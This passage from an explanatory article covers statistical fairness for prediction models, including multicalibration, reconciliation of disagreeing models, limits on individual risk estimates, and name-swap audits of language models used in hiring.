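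For approval rates, the rule is

P(g) × |P(approved | g) − P(approved)| ≤ γ

for every group g in the collection, where P(g) is the group's share of the population. If γ is 0.01, the approval rate in a group that makes up 20 percent of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 5 percentage points. In a group that makes up 2 percent, it can differ by 50 points. The version for false positive rates works the same way but counts only people with a negative true outcome.

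The rule needs little data because small groups count for less. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 people are enough to estimate one share of the population to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, and about 3,200 are enough to do so for all 262,144 groups at once.

Computation is a bigger obstacle, because each extra attribute doubles the number of groups to check. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the standard problem of finding a rule that predicts labels better than guessing when no available rule fits them exactly. The two problems correspond because membership in a group with an unusually high approval rate helps predict who gets approved. No known efficient method solves this problem in every case, even for simple rules such as lists of conditions. Ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice, so an auditor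 can use them to search for unfair groups, but an unfair group may still exist even if the search finds none.

Kearns and colleagues trained a fair classifier through a game in which an auditor repeatedly finds the group with the worst violation and a learner adjusts the classifier. They tested a fast version on data about crime in US communities. It approximately equalized false positive rates across groups defined by weighted sums of 18 protected attributes, and the classifier still made useful predictions. This version's auditor relied on simple regression, so it could have missed some violations.

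### Accurate predictions in every subgroup

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are not always a sign of discrimination. In their example, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80 percent chance of rain in one city and a 20 percent chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match the frequency of rain exactly, but their errors on dry days are much larger in the first city. Equalizing those errors would make the forecasts worse.

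They propose multicalibration instead, which requires

|P(Y = 1 | S, R = v) − v| ≤ α

for every group S in a large collection and every score v, where Y is the outcome and R is the score. In other words, the scores must be calibrated within every group, up to a small error α. The definition exempts up to a share α of each group, because nobody can check scores that only a few members receive.

The groups don't have to involve race or any other protected attribute. They might be all the groups that a rule with four conditions can define, such as women over 60 who have diabetes and live in a city. A hundred yes-or-no features give about 63 million such groups.

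Multicalibration checks each score separately within a group, while a simpler requirement called multiaccuracy checks only that the group's average score matches its average outcome. Suppose every member of a group has a 50 percent chance of repaying a loan. A model could give half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0, and the average would still be right. Multiaccuracy would allow these scores even though everyone has the same chance of repaying, but multicalibration would not.

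### Correcting one group at a time

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues looks for groups whose scores are wrong and shifts them.

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from an existing model.
2. Divide the scores into narrow bands.
3. For each group and band, compare the average score with the share of people who had the outcome. Skip any combination that contains too few people.
4. If the two differ by more than the permitted error, shift the scores of everyone in that group and band by the difference.
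5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no large differences remain, then give everyone in the same band the same score.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 0.3 risk of a serious complication for each of 1,000 patients, and 300 of them have one. The score is calibrated for the 1,000 as a whole, but the algorithm finds a subgroup of 200 with a much higher complication rate.

| | Patients | Complications | Rate | New score |
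|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.45 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 210 | 26.25% | 0.2625 |

If the hospital offers extra care to patients with a risk above 0.4, everyone in the subgroup would have missed it before the correction.

Because groups overlap, a correction for one can disturb another. Raising the scores of older patients may make them too high for older patients who exercise, whose scores the algorithm then has to lower. But it can't go on making corrections forever, because each one reduces the total squared difference between scores and outcomes. When it shifts n people by δ, the total falls by nδ². In the example, the two shifts reduce it by

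200 × 0.15² + 800 × 0.0375² = 5.625,

from 210 to about 204.4. If everyone starts at 0.5, the average squared difference is 0.25, and it can't fall below zero. So if each correction shifts at least 1 percent of people by at least 0.05, there can be at most

0.25 / (0.01 × 0.05²) = 10,000

corrections, however many groups the collection contains.

Multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that applying it to any existing model raises the average squared error by at most a small multiple of α. If the corrections change the model's scores a lot, they make the model more accurate.

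The real algorithm also has to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. Every correction changes people's scores, so which groups it checks next depends on earlier results from the same sample. To limit overfitting, the algorithm submits its guess of a group's average outcome, and a separate procedure returns a new value only if the guess is far off. The procedure adds noise, a technique from privacy research, so that no single person's record has much influence.

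### How fine the groups can be

Corrected scores can still hide large differences in risk. Of the 200 patients in the subgroup, 100 might have a risk near 90 percent and 100 a risk near zero. A score of 0.45 is right on average for the subgroup but badly wrong for every patient in it. If a blood test separates the two kinds of patient, and the collection includes a group defined by that test, the algorithm will detect the difference. If the hospital never recorded the test, giving all 200 a score of 0.45 satisfies the definition.

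Smaller groups would get closer to individuals, but they also give less reliable averages. For 100 people with a rate of 45 percent, the standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

so a 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 55 percent. With 25 people the standard error is 0.1, and getting it down to 0.01 takes about 2,500. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If 10,000 separate groups of 100 people all have a true risk of 30 percent, several hundred will show a rate at least nine points too high or too low by chance. Correcting those groups would make their scores worse.

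*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how the amount of data must grow as the permitted error, ε, shrinks. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Permitted error | Ordinary calibration, 1/ε² | Multicalibration at best, 1/ε³ | Original algorithm, 1/ε⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 trillion |
| Extra data to halve the error | 4 times | 8 times | 128 times |

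Ordinary calibration needs few samples because a model can satisfy it by giving everyone the overall average. With a rich enough collection of groups, this no longer works, and the model has to estimate how risk varies from person to person. This can happen even when there is only one feature and risk rises steadily with it. If the number of groups stays fixed, the number of samples needed is again of the order of 1/ε². A model can then give each person the average for their combination of groups, though 20 overlapping groups can form more than a million combinations. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds that the number of samples needed rises to 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁵ for some targets more complex than an average.

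The 1/ε³ result has two drawbacks for individuals. First, it weights each group's error by the group's size, so the weighted error of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population can never exceed 0.01, however wrong its scores are. Second, the methods known to reach this rate build on algorithms from 2025 and draw each person's score at random, so the same patient could get a different score if the hospital ran the model again.

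### Use and tests in medicine

Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli healthcare organization, used multicalibration early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had no records of COVID-19 patients to help predict who was likely to die. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) describe training a model on other severe infections, using data on about a million members, and then applying multicalibration to match its predictions to published COVID-19 death rates by age and sex. Clalit began using the model around mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death. It phoned members with a predicted risk of at least 10 percent to warn them, and if those members became infected, doctors reconsidered them for hospital admission.

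The researchers later checked the predictions against 4,179 patients, of whom 143 died. A cutoff of 5 percent flagged 15 percent of the patients, including 88 percent of those who died. The criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention flagged 40 percent, including 98 percent of those who died. The original model's predictions were too low, and the correction made them much better. But the correction used only age and sex, and the main check covered all patients together, so this is weak evidence that multicalibration protects small groups.

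In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) studied two established prediction tools, one for heart disease and stroke and one for bone fractures, using records of more than a million patients for each. Both tools were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for many combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Correcting the subgroup calibration reduced its variance across groups by 98.8 percent for the heart tool and 94.3 percent for the fracture tool. The standard deviation fell by about 89 and 76 percent, respectively.

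According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, each group in this test had at least 5,000 members. At a risk of 5 percent, that gives a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers therefore had enough data for reliable corrections, but they did not test smaller groups. They checked the results on separate patients, though from the same organization.

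### When a separate correction helps

A well-trained model may already be close to multicalibrated, because training that reduces prediction errors also corrects many of the patterns a group-by-group search would find. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* by running correction algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. The table shows the calibration error in the worst group for four models. Isotonic regression is an ordinary calibration method that adjusts all scores without using group membership.

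| Model and data | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Language model, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Neural network, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Multicalibration greatly improved naive Bayes, a simple method that tends to give overconfident scores, but ordinary calibration achieved most of that gain. Models that were already well calibrated gained little on most tabular data, though a set of mortgage applications was an exception. On images and text, the original multicalibration algorithm improved results for the worst group in five of six cases.

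The correction needs data that the designer could otherwise use for training. On the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when Hansen and colleagues reserved 40 percent of the training data for the correction, but accuracy was highest when they reserved 10 percent. The choice changed accuracy by about two percentage points. Existing algorithms also repeatedly round predictions to a fixed set of values, which *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies as another difficulty.

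These experiments used only 10 to 20 groups per dataset. They suggest that a good model often doesn't need a separate correction for a short list of groups, but they don't test the much larger collections that multicalibration was designed for.

### Choosing features instead of groups

Somebody has to choose which groups the guarantee covers. Hansen and colleagues picked groups they thought practitioners would consider sensitive, such as Black women or married people over 60. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers often struggle to list the groups, and that the list may have to change when laws or policies do. Its method, developed mainly at Meta, needs only a list of features.

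MCGrad uses boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It gives the trees the original model's score as a feature. A branch can then pick out, for example, people with scores between 0.25 and 0.35 who are over 60 and live in Spain, and adjust their scores. Since this changes the scores, MCGrad repeats the process with the new scores until another round no longer improves predictions on separate data. It can also leave the original model unchanged.

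On 11 public datasets, Tax and colleagues measured the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any of a very large number of groups. MCGrad reduced this measure by an average of 56 percent, compared with 1 percent for the original algorithm, which worked from a short list of groups. On the groups in that list, the reductions were 54 percent for MCGrad and 36 percent for the original algorithm. Part of MCGrad's advantage may come from adding a more powerful model, because the starting predictions came from logistic regression, which can't represent many of the patterns that trees can.

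Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests, it beat an ordinary calibration method on 24 of 27 models. These results show that the method is practical to run at this scale and usually improves models, but because they measure overall performance, they don't show how much it helps any particular group.

Listing features still leaves important choices to the designer. Kearns and colleagues sensibly define groups only by protected attributes. If a lender had to approve people at equal rates across groups defined by past defaults, it couldn't take defaults into account. Multicalibration can use any feature, because a model that gave everyone their true probability would be calibrated for every group. A designer who leaves out a relevant feature therefore removes protection without making the model more accurate.

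The designer also chooses how small a group can be. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* limits the calibration error to 0.01 in every combination of group and score band that contains at least 0.1 percent of the sample. In a sample of 100,000, such a combination could have 100 patients and a standard error of up to 0.05, five times the permitted error.

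Even after a designer has chosen the groups, checking them all may be impossible. The original algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the same problem that Kearns and colleagues encountered. Decision trees search much faster but can miss groups, so the designer can't be certain that every group is calibrated.

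### What the records have to be like

Neither version requires a distance between people, a functional form, a consistent judge or repeated decisions about the same person, but both assume that the sample represents the people the model will score. A lender's records usually break this assumption, because they show repayment only for applicants it approved. If past loan officers approved only exceptional applicants from one neighbourhood, the records will overstate how often the neighbourhood's other residents would repay.

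Changes in the population can also undo the corrections. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that MCGrad had made worse and found that most involved mistakes by engineers, such as training and testing on clearly different populations. But the corrections can still work after some changes. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, 2025) applied multiaccuracy to one population and tested it on others that differed in place and time or through migration. In the new populations, it reduced the average calibration error across groups by 72 percent and the variance by 71 percent.

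Multicalibration also requires the recorded outcome to be the one that matters. If the records show arrests rather than crimes, a calibrated model reproduces any bias in policing, and adding more groups only reproduces it in finer detail. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration doesn't address unfair data. Requiring equal approval rates would be less sensitive to this bias, since those rates don't depend on recorded outcomes, but it would also ignore any real differences between groups.

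### What the guarantee means for one patient

A patient in the subgroup of 200 with a score of 0.45 could still have a risk near 90 percent or near zero. The guarantee is only that about 45 percent of the people with that score in each large enough group have the complication, apart from the exempt share. The patient may belong to thousands of these groups, and the more there are, the fewer ways the model can be inaccurate for people like them.

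The guarantee also doesn't require similar people to get similar scores. If no group in the collection depends on the blood test, a model that ignores it and gives all 200 patients 0.45 can be multicalibrated, and so can a model that uses it to give half of them 0.9 and the other half zero. To address this, Kim and colleagues later combined large collections of groups with a distance, but their rule also applies only to averages.

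## When two accurate models disagree about the same person

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person very different scores. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers. One model predicts default from whether borrowers rent or own their home, and the other from whether they have held their job for a long time.

| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted | Housing model | Job model |
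|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, long in their job | 400 | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Renters, long in their job | 100 | 20% | 44% | 12% |
| Owners, new to their job | 100 | 20% | 12% | 44% |
| Renters, new to their job | 400 | 50% | 44% | 44% |

Both models are calibrated and have an average squared error of 0.176. Ana rents and has been in her job for ten years, so her risk of default is 44 percent under one model and 12 percent under the other. If the lender rejects everyone above 30 percent, whether she gets the loan depends on which model the lender chose.

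### Why nobody can observe Ana's risk

Even after the loan ends, the lender will know only whether Ana defaulted, not whether her chance of default had been 12 percent or 44 percent. The lender can estimate that chance from borrowers like her, but the estimate depends on what "like her" means. The default rate is 44 percent among renters, 12 percent among people who have been in their job a long time, and 20 percent among people in both groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

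*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates the reference class problem with the risk that a man named Sam will die within a year. An insurer could match Sam to others by age, sex and smoking, then add details such as diet and exercise. Each addition can change the death rate among the matches, and eventually no one else matches Sam. Dawid considers whether the rate might settle at some "deep" risk as the information grows, but he finds little evidence for this, and the matches run out before anyone could check. The problem is familiar in medicine, where *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes valid methods that assign very different risks to the same patient.

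Dawid then takes the opposite approach, starting with a forecast for each individual and testing the forecasts against group frequencies. The basic test is calibration, and a stricter one requires a weather forecaster to be calibrated on every subset of days that the forecaster's own information could pick out, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain. Two forecasters who use the same information and pass every such test must eventually agree. But this holds only in the limit of an infinite sequence, so changing the forecast for any one day or person doesn't affect whether a forecaster passes.

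Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, though he would keep the term for practical use. For a parole board assessing a prisoner's risk of violence, he suggests trusting a forecaster whose past forecasts matched what happened. He adds that a law could limit forecasts to a few characteristics, which would make them easier to check but less specific to the prisoner.

On this view, neither of the lender's models is right about Ana, but the records can still show that a model is wrong about a group she belongs to.

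### How large the disagreements are

Researchers call a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) built such sets from different types of model that were right about 65 to 70 percent of the time. For each person, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores the models gave. A method described below reduced the average gap by 0.202, so the average was originally at least 20 percentage points. Two models that a lender would consider may differ less, because the researchers deliberately varied the models, and adding models to a set can widen the gap but never narrow it.

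Accuracy limits how often yes-or-no predictions can conflict. When two models disagree about someone, exactly one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong about 10 percent of people can disagree about at most 20 percent. At an error rate of 32 percent, which the unconstrained COMPAS model had in the student experiment, the limit is 64 percent. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds, as expected, that more accurate medical models conflict less. When they do conflict, a patient's result can depend on the random seed, the arbitrary number used to start training.

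Watson-Daniels and colleagues, cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), found that scores vary most across models near the decision cutoff and that this disproportionately affects members of minority groups. The choice of model can also affect whole groups. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a model picked at random from a Rashomon set may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory model in it.

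A lender can measure this disagreement without training a large number of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small set of models, if they differ in both training data and settings, can closely match the level of disagreement found among roughly two million. It is less clear how much this disagreement affects final decisions when a person makes them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that earlier research generally did not test this.

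### Correcting whichever model is further off

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to use a disagreement to improve the models.

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than a chosen gap. If there are few such people, stop.
2. Divide them according to which model gives the higher score.
3. In each part, compare each model's average score with the share of people who had the outcome.
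4. Pick the largest error, taking into account how many people it affects, and shift that model's scores in that part by the difference.
5. Repeat with the corrected models.

With a gap of 0.2, the lender's models disagree about 200 people. Among the renters who have been in their job for a long time, 20 percent defaulted. The housing model is off by 24 points for this group and the job model by 8, so the procedure corrects the housing model, and Ana's score under it falls from 44 to 20 percent. Among the owners who are new to their job, the procedure corrects the job model in the same way. Each correction reduces a model's average squared error by 0.1 × 0.24² ≈ 0.006. The two models then differ by at most 8 points, so the procedure stops.

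There is always an error to correct while the models disagree substantially. Suppose 10 percent of people get scores 0.4 apart, and the same model gives the higher score each time. The two averages for these people are also 0.4 apart, so the true rate can't be closer than 0.2 to both. At least one model is therefore off by 0.2 or more on average, and correcting it reduces its squared error by at least

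0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004.

If one model gives higher scores to some of these people and the other model gives higher scores to the rest, the larger of the two groups still contains at least 5 percent of the population, which guarantees a reduction of at least 0.002.

As with multicalibration, the corrections must stop because squared error can't fall below zero. If each model starts with an error of at most 0.25, there can be at most 0.5 / 0.002 = 250 corrections. The full algorithm rounds its corrections, which doubles this limit.

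Roth and colleagues conclude that two models can't disagree substantially if both are equally accurate and neither can be improved. They think such disagreements arise because developers look for the best model of a fixed type, such as a small decision tree. A corrected model no longer has to be of that type.

The procedure needs data that neither model was trained on. The number of records must grow in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), where α is the share of people the models may still disagree about and ε is the gap that counts as disagreement. Halving α requires eight times as many records, and halving ε requires four times as many. The number of records needed doesn't depend on how complex the models are.

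Roth and colleagues also extend the method so that outsiders can contest a model. A challenger names a group, and the model's owner checks the group's average score against a reserved set of records. If the group is large enough and the average is clearly wrong, the owner corrects the model. With techniques that prevent overfitting, the number of challenges the owner can check with one set of records grows exponentially with the size of the set.

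### Reconciliation on real data

Behzad and colleagues ran the procedure 4,517 times on five datasets, including COMPAS, the Adult data and German credit records. They used pairs of models with similar accuracy whose scores differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5 percent of people. The theoretical limit ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds, depending on the pair, but the procedure always finished within seven. On separate test data, it eliminated disagreements of more than 0.2 in nearly every case, and the models generally became more accurate.

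In another test, the researchers replaced one model's scores for a racial minority with random numbers. After reconciliation, that model did almost as well on the minority as the intact one, because the random scores differed from better ones and the data showed which were wrong.

However, a gap of up to 0.2 counts as agreement. Two reconciled models could give Ana risks of 25 and 40 percent, and a lender with a cutoff of 30 percent would approve her under only one of them. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) shows that decisions based on reconciled predictions can even be substantially worse, and extends the procedure so that the models also approximately agree on the best action for each person.

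With more than two models, the result of reconciliation depends on the order in which it processes them. On the Adult data, one order led to a final squared error of 0.155 and another to 0.146. On COMPAS, the remaining disagreement differed by more than 0.1 between some orders. So some of the arbitrariness moves from the choice of model to the choice of order. Averaging the models' scores avoids this, and where Behzad and colleagues compared the two methods, the squared error was 0.13 lower with averaging. Reconciliation worked better than averaging when some of the models were very bad.

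### Agreement without truth

After reconciliation, both of the lender's models still put the default risk of renters who are new to their job at 44 percent, although half of them defaulted. The procedure never examines these 400 people because the models agreed about them from the start.

No amount of outcome data can rule out every error that the models share. Roth and colleagues imagine a world where the chance of rain is one half every day. In a second world, God chose half of the days at random in advance, and it is certain to rain on those days and certain to stay dry on the others. The records look the same in both worlds, but the probability of rain differs on every day.

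Agreement is even weaker evidence when models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models do. Some ordinary training methods also produce agreement without any reconciliation. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves this for four methods, including boosting, which MCGrad uses. The expected disagreement between two separately trained models shrinks to zero as the number of boosting rounds grows. This would protect Ana from an arbitrary choice of model, but her score could still be wrong.

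Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, one of the 1 percent of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They can't say what his true probability is, but there are few enough people like him that a lender could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score is more favourable.

### Why no method can give everyone a short, reliable range

Ana might reasonably ask for a margin of error, such as a risk of default between 15 and 25 percent. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asks whether a method can provide such ranges without assuming anything about how features relate to outcomes. The ranges have to contain the true probability for only 90 percent of new applicants on average.

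Barber proves that this is impossible when the features are so detailed that no two people share them, unless outcomes are nearly certain. Any method that meets the 90 percent requirement for every possible population must also produce ranges that contain the person's actual outcome, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90 percent of the time. It can therefore rarely give a range like 0.15 to 0.25, which contains neither value.

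The proof resembles the story about rain. Suppose everyone's chance of default is one half, and the lender has 1,000 records. Now imagine a fixed list of a billion people, where a coin toss has decided whether each person is certain to default or certain to repay. If the lender's records came from this list, the chance of anyone appearing twice would be at most 1,000² / 1,000,000,000, or 0.1 percent. Without repeats, the records look just like those from the first population. The method has to work for the list too, and there each person's probability equals their outcome, so its ranges must usually contain the outcome. Since the records don't show which population they came from, the ranges must also usually contain the outcome in the first population. A longer list makes the chance of a repeat as small as one likes.

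The theorem also gives a minimum average length for the ranges. The table shows this minimum for 90 percent ranges when everyone has the same true probability.

| True probability | Minimum average length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.05 |

A useless method achieves the figure in the first row by giving nine people in ten, chosen at random, the whole range from 0 to 1 and the rest an empty range. More data can't improve on this, because the minimum doesn't depend on the number of records.

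Assumptions can narrow the ranges. If the lender knows how gradually risk changes with the features, or the mathematical form of the relationship between them, it can learn about Ana from people who merely resemble her. But these are the strong assumptions that Chouldechova and Roth hoped to avoid.

### When some people share the same features

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study the cases between many people sharing each combination of features and no two people sharing one. They prove that short ranges are possible only if the number of combinations that cover most of the population is well below the square of the number of records. The table applies this result to 10,000 records, assuming every combination is equally common. The last column ignores constants.

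| Yes-or-no features | Combinations | Expected pairs with identical features | Shortest possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 49,000 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1 million | 48 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 0.05 | Doesn't shrink with more data until the records are far more numerous |

In the middle row, the lender has never seen most of the combinations of features, but it can still learn from the 48 pairs of people with identical features. If everyone's chance of default is one half, the two people in a pair will have the same outcome about half the time. If a coin toss fixed the outcome for each combination in advance, they will always have the same outcome. The lender can therefore use the pairs to distinguish the two populations that looked the same in Barber's proof.

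Lee and Barber use this to check an existing model. They take two people with identical features, subtract the model's score from each person's outcome, and multiply the two differences. Averaging these products cancels out chance variation and leaves the square of the model's error for that combination of features. The result is a single margin for everyone, which is small only if the model was already accurate.

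The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that if the number of combinations stays fixed, the lengths of the ranges shrink towards zero as records accumulate. A lender could therefore get short ranges by recording only a few features about each applicant. But Ana's range would describe the average risk of everyone whose file has the same entries as hers, and someone would still have to choose which features to record.

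### Predictions that pass every available test

A more modest goal is to make predictions that nobody can refute with the outcomes available. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose a standard based on simulated outcomes. For each person, a computer draws an outcome using the model's predicted probability. The model meets the standard if no test in a chosen collection can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones:

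|P(A accepts a real case) − P(A accepts a simulated case)| ≤ ε

for every test A, where a case consists of a person and an outcome. If half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no test can tell which are which, a model that gives everyone a 50 percent chance passes.

The standard becomes stricter as the tests get more access to the model. In the researchers' example, a medical board examines a model that predicts five-year survival.

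- At the lowest level, the board sees only patients and outcomes. Passing is then essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy.
- If the board also sees each patient's predicted probability, passing is essentially equivalent to multicalibration.
- At the third level, the board can ask the model about any patient, including invented ones.
- At the highest level, it can read the model's code.

Meeting the two higher levels can require a much larger model, and under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, this increase in size is unavoidable. The researchers see the difference between the levels as scientific support for letting auditors query a court's risk tool rather than only see its past predictions.

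The standard still doesn't determine Ana's score, because two models can pass the same tests and give her different scores. If they disagree about many people, though, reconciliation uses the disagreement to define a new test that at least one of them will fail.

### Which promises to individuals remain possible

Barber's limit applies to guarantees that depend on each person's true probability. The table covers the case where people hardly ever share the same features, outcomes are uncertain, and the lender makes no assumption about how features relate to outcomes.

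| Promise to Ana | Possible under the limit? |
|---|---|
| Your score is within five points of your true risk | No |
| Nobody with a worse true chance of repaying will be favoured over you | Only by giving everyone the same chance |
| Someone at distance 0.1 from you will have a chance within 0.1 of yours | Yes, if someone states the distance |
| Over many decisions, your error rate will be about the same as other people's | Yes, with the exceptions that the definition allows |
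| Scores will match outcomes in every large group on a published list | Yes, on average within each group |

The second row is meritocratic fairness. Suppose Ana has an 80 percent chance of repaying and Ben has a 30 percent chance. If coin tosses with these odds had fixed everyone's outcome in advance, Ben would be certain to repay and Ana certain to default in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent of such pairs. A lender that always favoured the person with Ana's odds would favour the worse applicant in those cases, and it couldn't tell from its records which cases these were. Joseph and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming the relation between features and repayment had a known form.

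The lender can check the Lipschitz condition in the third row without knowing anyone's true risk, but this depends on how the regulator defines the distance between two people. If it is the difference between their recorded incomes, the condition has no effect. If it is the difference between their true chances of repaying, the lender again needs numbers that nobody can observe.

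## Testing with matched applications that differ in one attribute

Checking the Lipschitz condition requires someone to state how far apart two people are. A tester can avoid most of this work by making up applications that differ in only one attribute. If two job applications are identical except that one comes from Emily and the other from Lakisha, almost everyone would agree that the applicants deserve the same treatment. The distance between them is therefore zero, so the condition requires that they have equal chances, and nobody has to decide how similar any other two applicants are.

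Social scientists have tested employers this way for decades, in what they call correspondence experiments. In the best-known one, from 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models. The researchers made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar clues. Eight models rated the versions from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White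 ones, though this gap varied more between models. When the researchers retested one model with reworded instructions, and with a mostly White school district in place of the real one, the pattern remained.

These tests are much easier to run on software than on employers. A tester needs a real vacancy to test an employer, and hundreds of fictitious applications for one job would overwhelm whoever reads them. A program can score any number of applications and can score the same one repeatedly.

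### An average gap and a single pair

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 language models pairs of profiles for real US job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The table shows how the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered when asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

| Answers | Pairs |
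|---|---|
| Same for both names | 22,628 |
| Yes only for the White name | 953 |
| Yes only for the Black name | 443 |

The average gap in favour of White names is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

If the race that a name suggests made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would split about evenly, like coin tosses. The actual split is more than 13 standard deviations from even, so chance can't plausibly explain it. This conclusion still holds after allowing for each posting appearing in several pairs.

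The counts prove much less about any single pair. The model preferred the Black name in 443 pairs, so swapping names can change its answer for reasons other than a general preference for one race, such as something peculiar to one name. If Lakisha is in one of the 953 pairs, she lost the interview because of her name, but the counts don't show that her race was the reason.

The average can also hide unequal treatment. If the 1,396 pairs had split evenly, the gap would have been zero, but the answer would still have depended on the name in 5.8 percent of pairs. Each of those pairs would violate the Lipschitz condition.

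It is even harder to prove discrimination by one human employer, because the tester can send only a few applications. If an employer calls back half of all applicants at random, and receives two applications with White names and two with Black names, it will call back both White applicants and neither Black one 1 time in 16. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, combine this weak evidence about each employer with evidence from the whole experiment about how common discrimination is. In one experiment, they estimate that at least 17 percent of all jobs discriminated by race, but that at least 85 percent of the jobs that called back both White applicants and neither Black one did. They calculate that a regulator who sent ten applications to each job could identify 7 to 10 percent of the discriminating jobs while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2 percent of the others.

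Software allows a better test of a single pair because the tester can run both versions many times. Repeated runs matter because a language model may give different answers to the same input. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical model repeatedly on identical cases, and two runs led to different actions 8.7 percent of the time. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. Setting a model to always choose its most likely answer stopped the disagreement in most, but not all, of the models tested this way.

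When a model's answers vary from run to run, comparing single answers is a poor way to detect a real difference between two applications. Suppose a model would invite Emily 60 percent of the time and Lakisha 50 percent of the time. If the tester ran each application once, the two answers would differ 50 percent of the time. But two answers for the same person would differ 48 percent of the time for Emily and 50 percent for Lakisha, an average of 49 percent, so the ten-point difference in their chances adds only one point. The Lipschitz condition restricts these chances of invitation, and with 1,000 runs of each application, the tester could estimate the difference between them to within about four points.

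### Why audits of language models disagree

Most newer models in the audit by Gao and colleagues favoured Black names and women's names, or showed no clear preference. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of them.

| Model | White names minus Black names | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
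| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training methods first overcorrected an earlier bias and then moved towards neutrality. But they tested only one model from 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5, possibly in a different version, rated minority applicants higher. The difference may come from the task as much as the model, since models rated full applications in one study and gave a yes or no on short profiles in the other.

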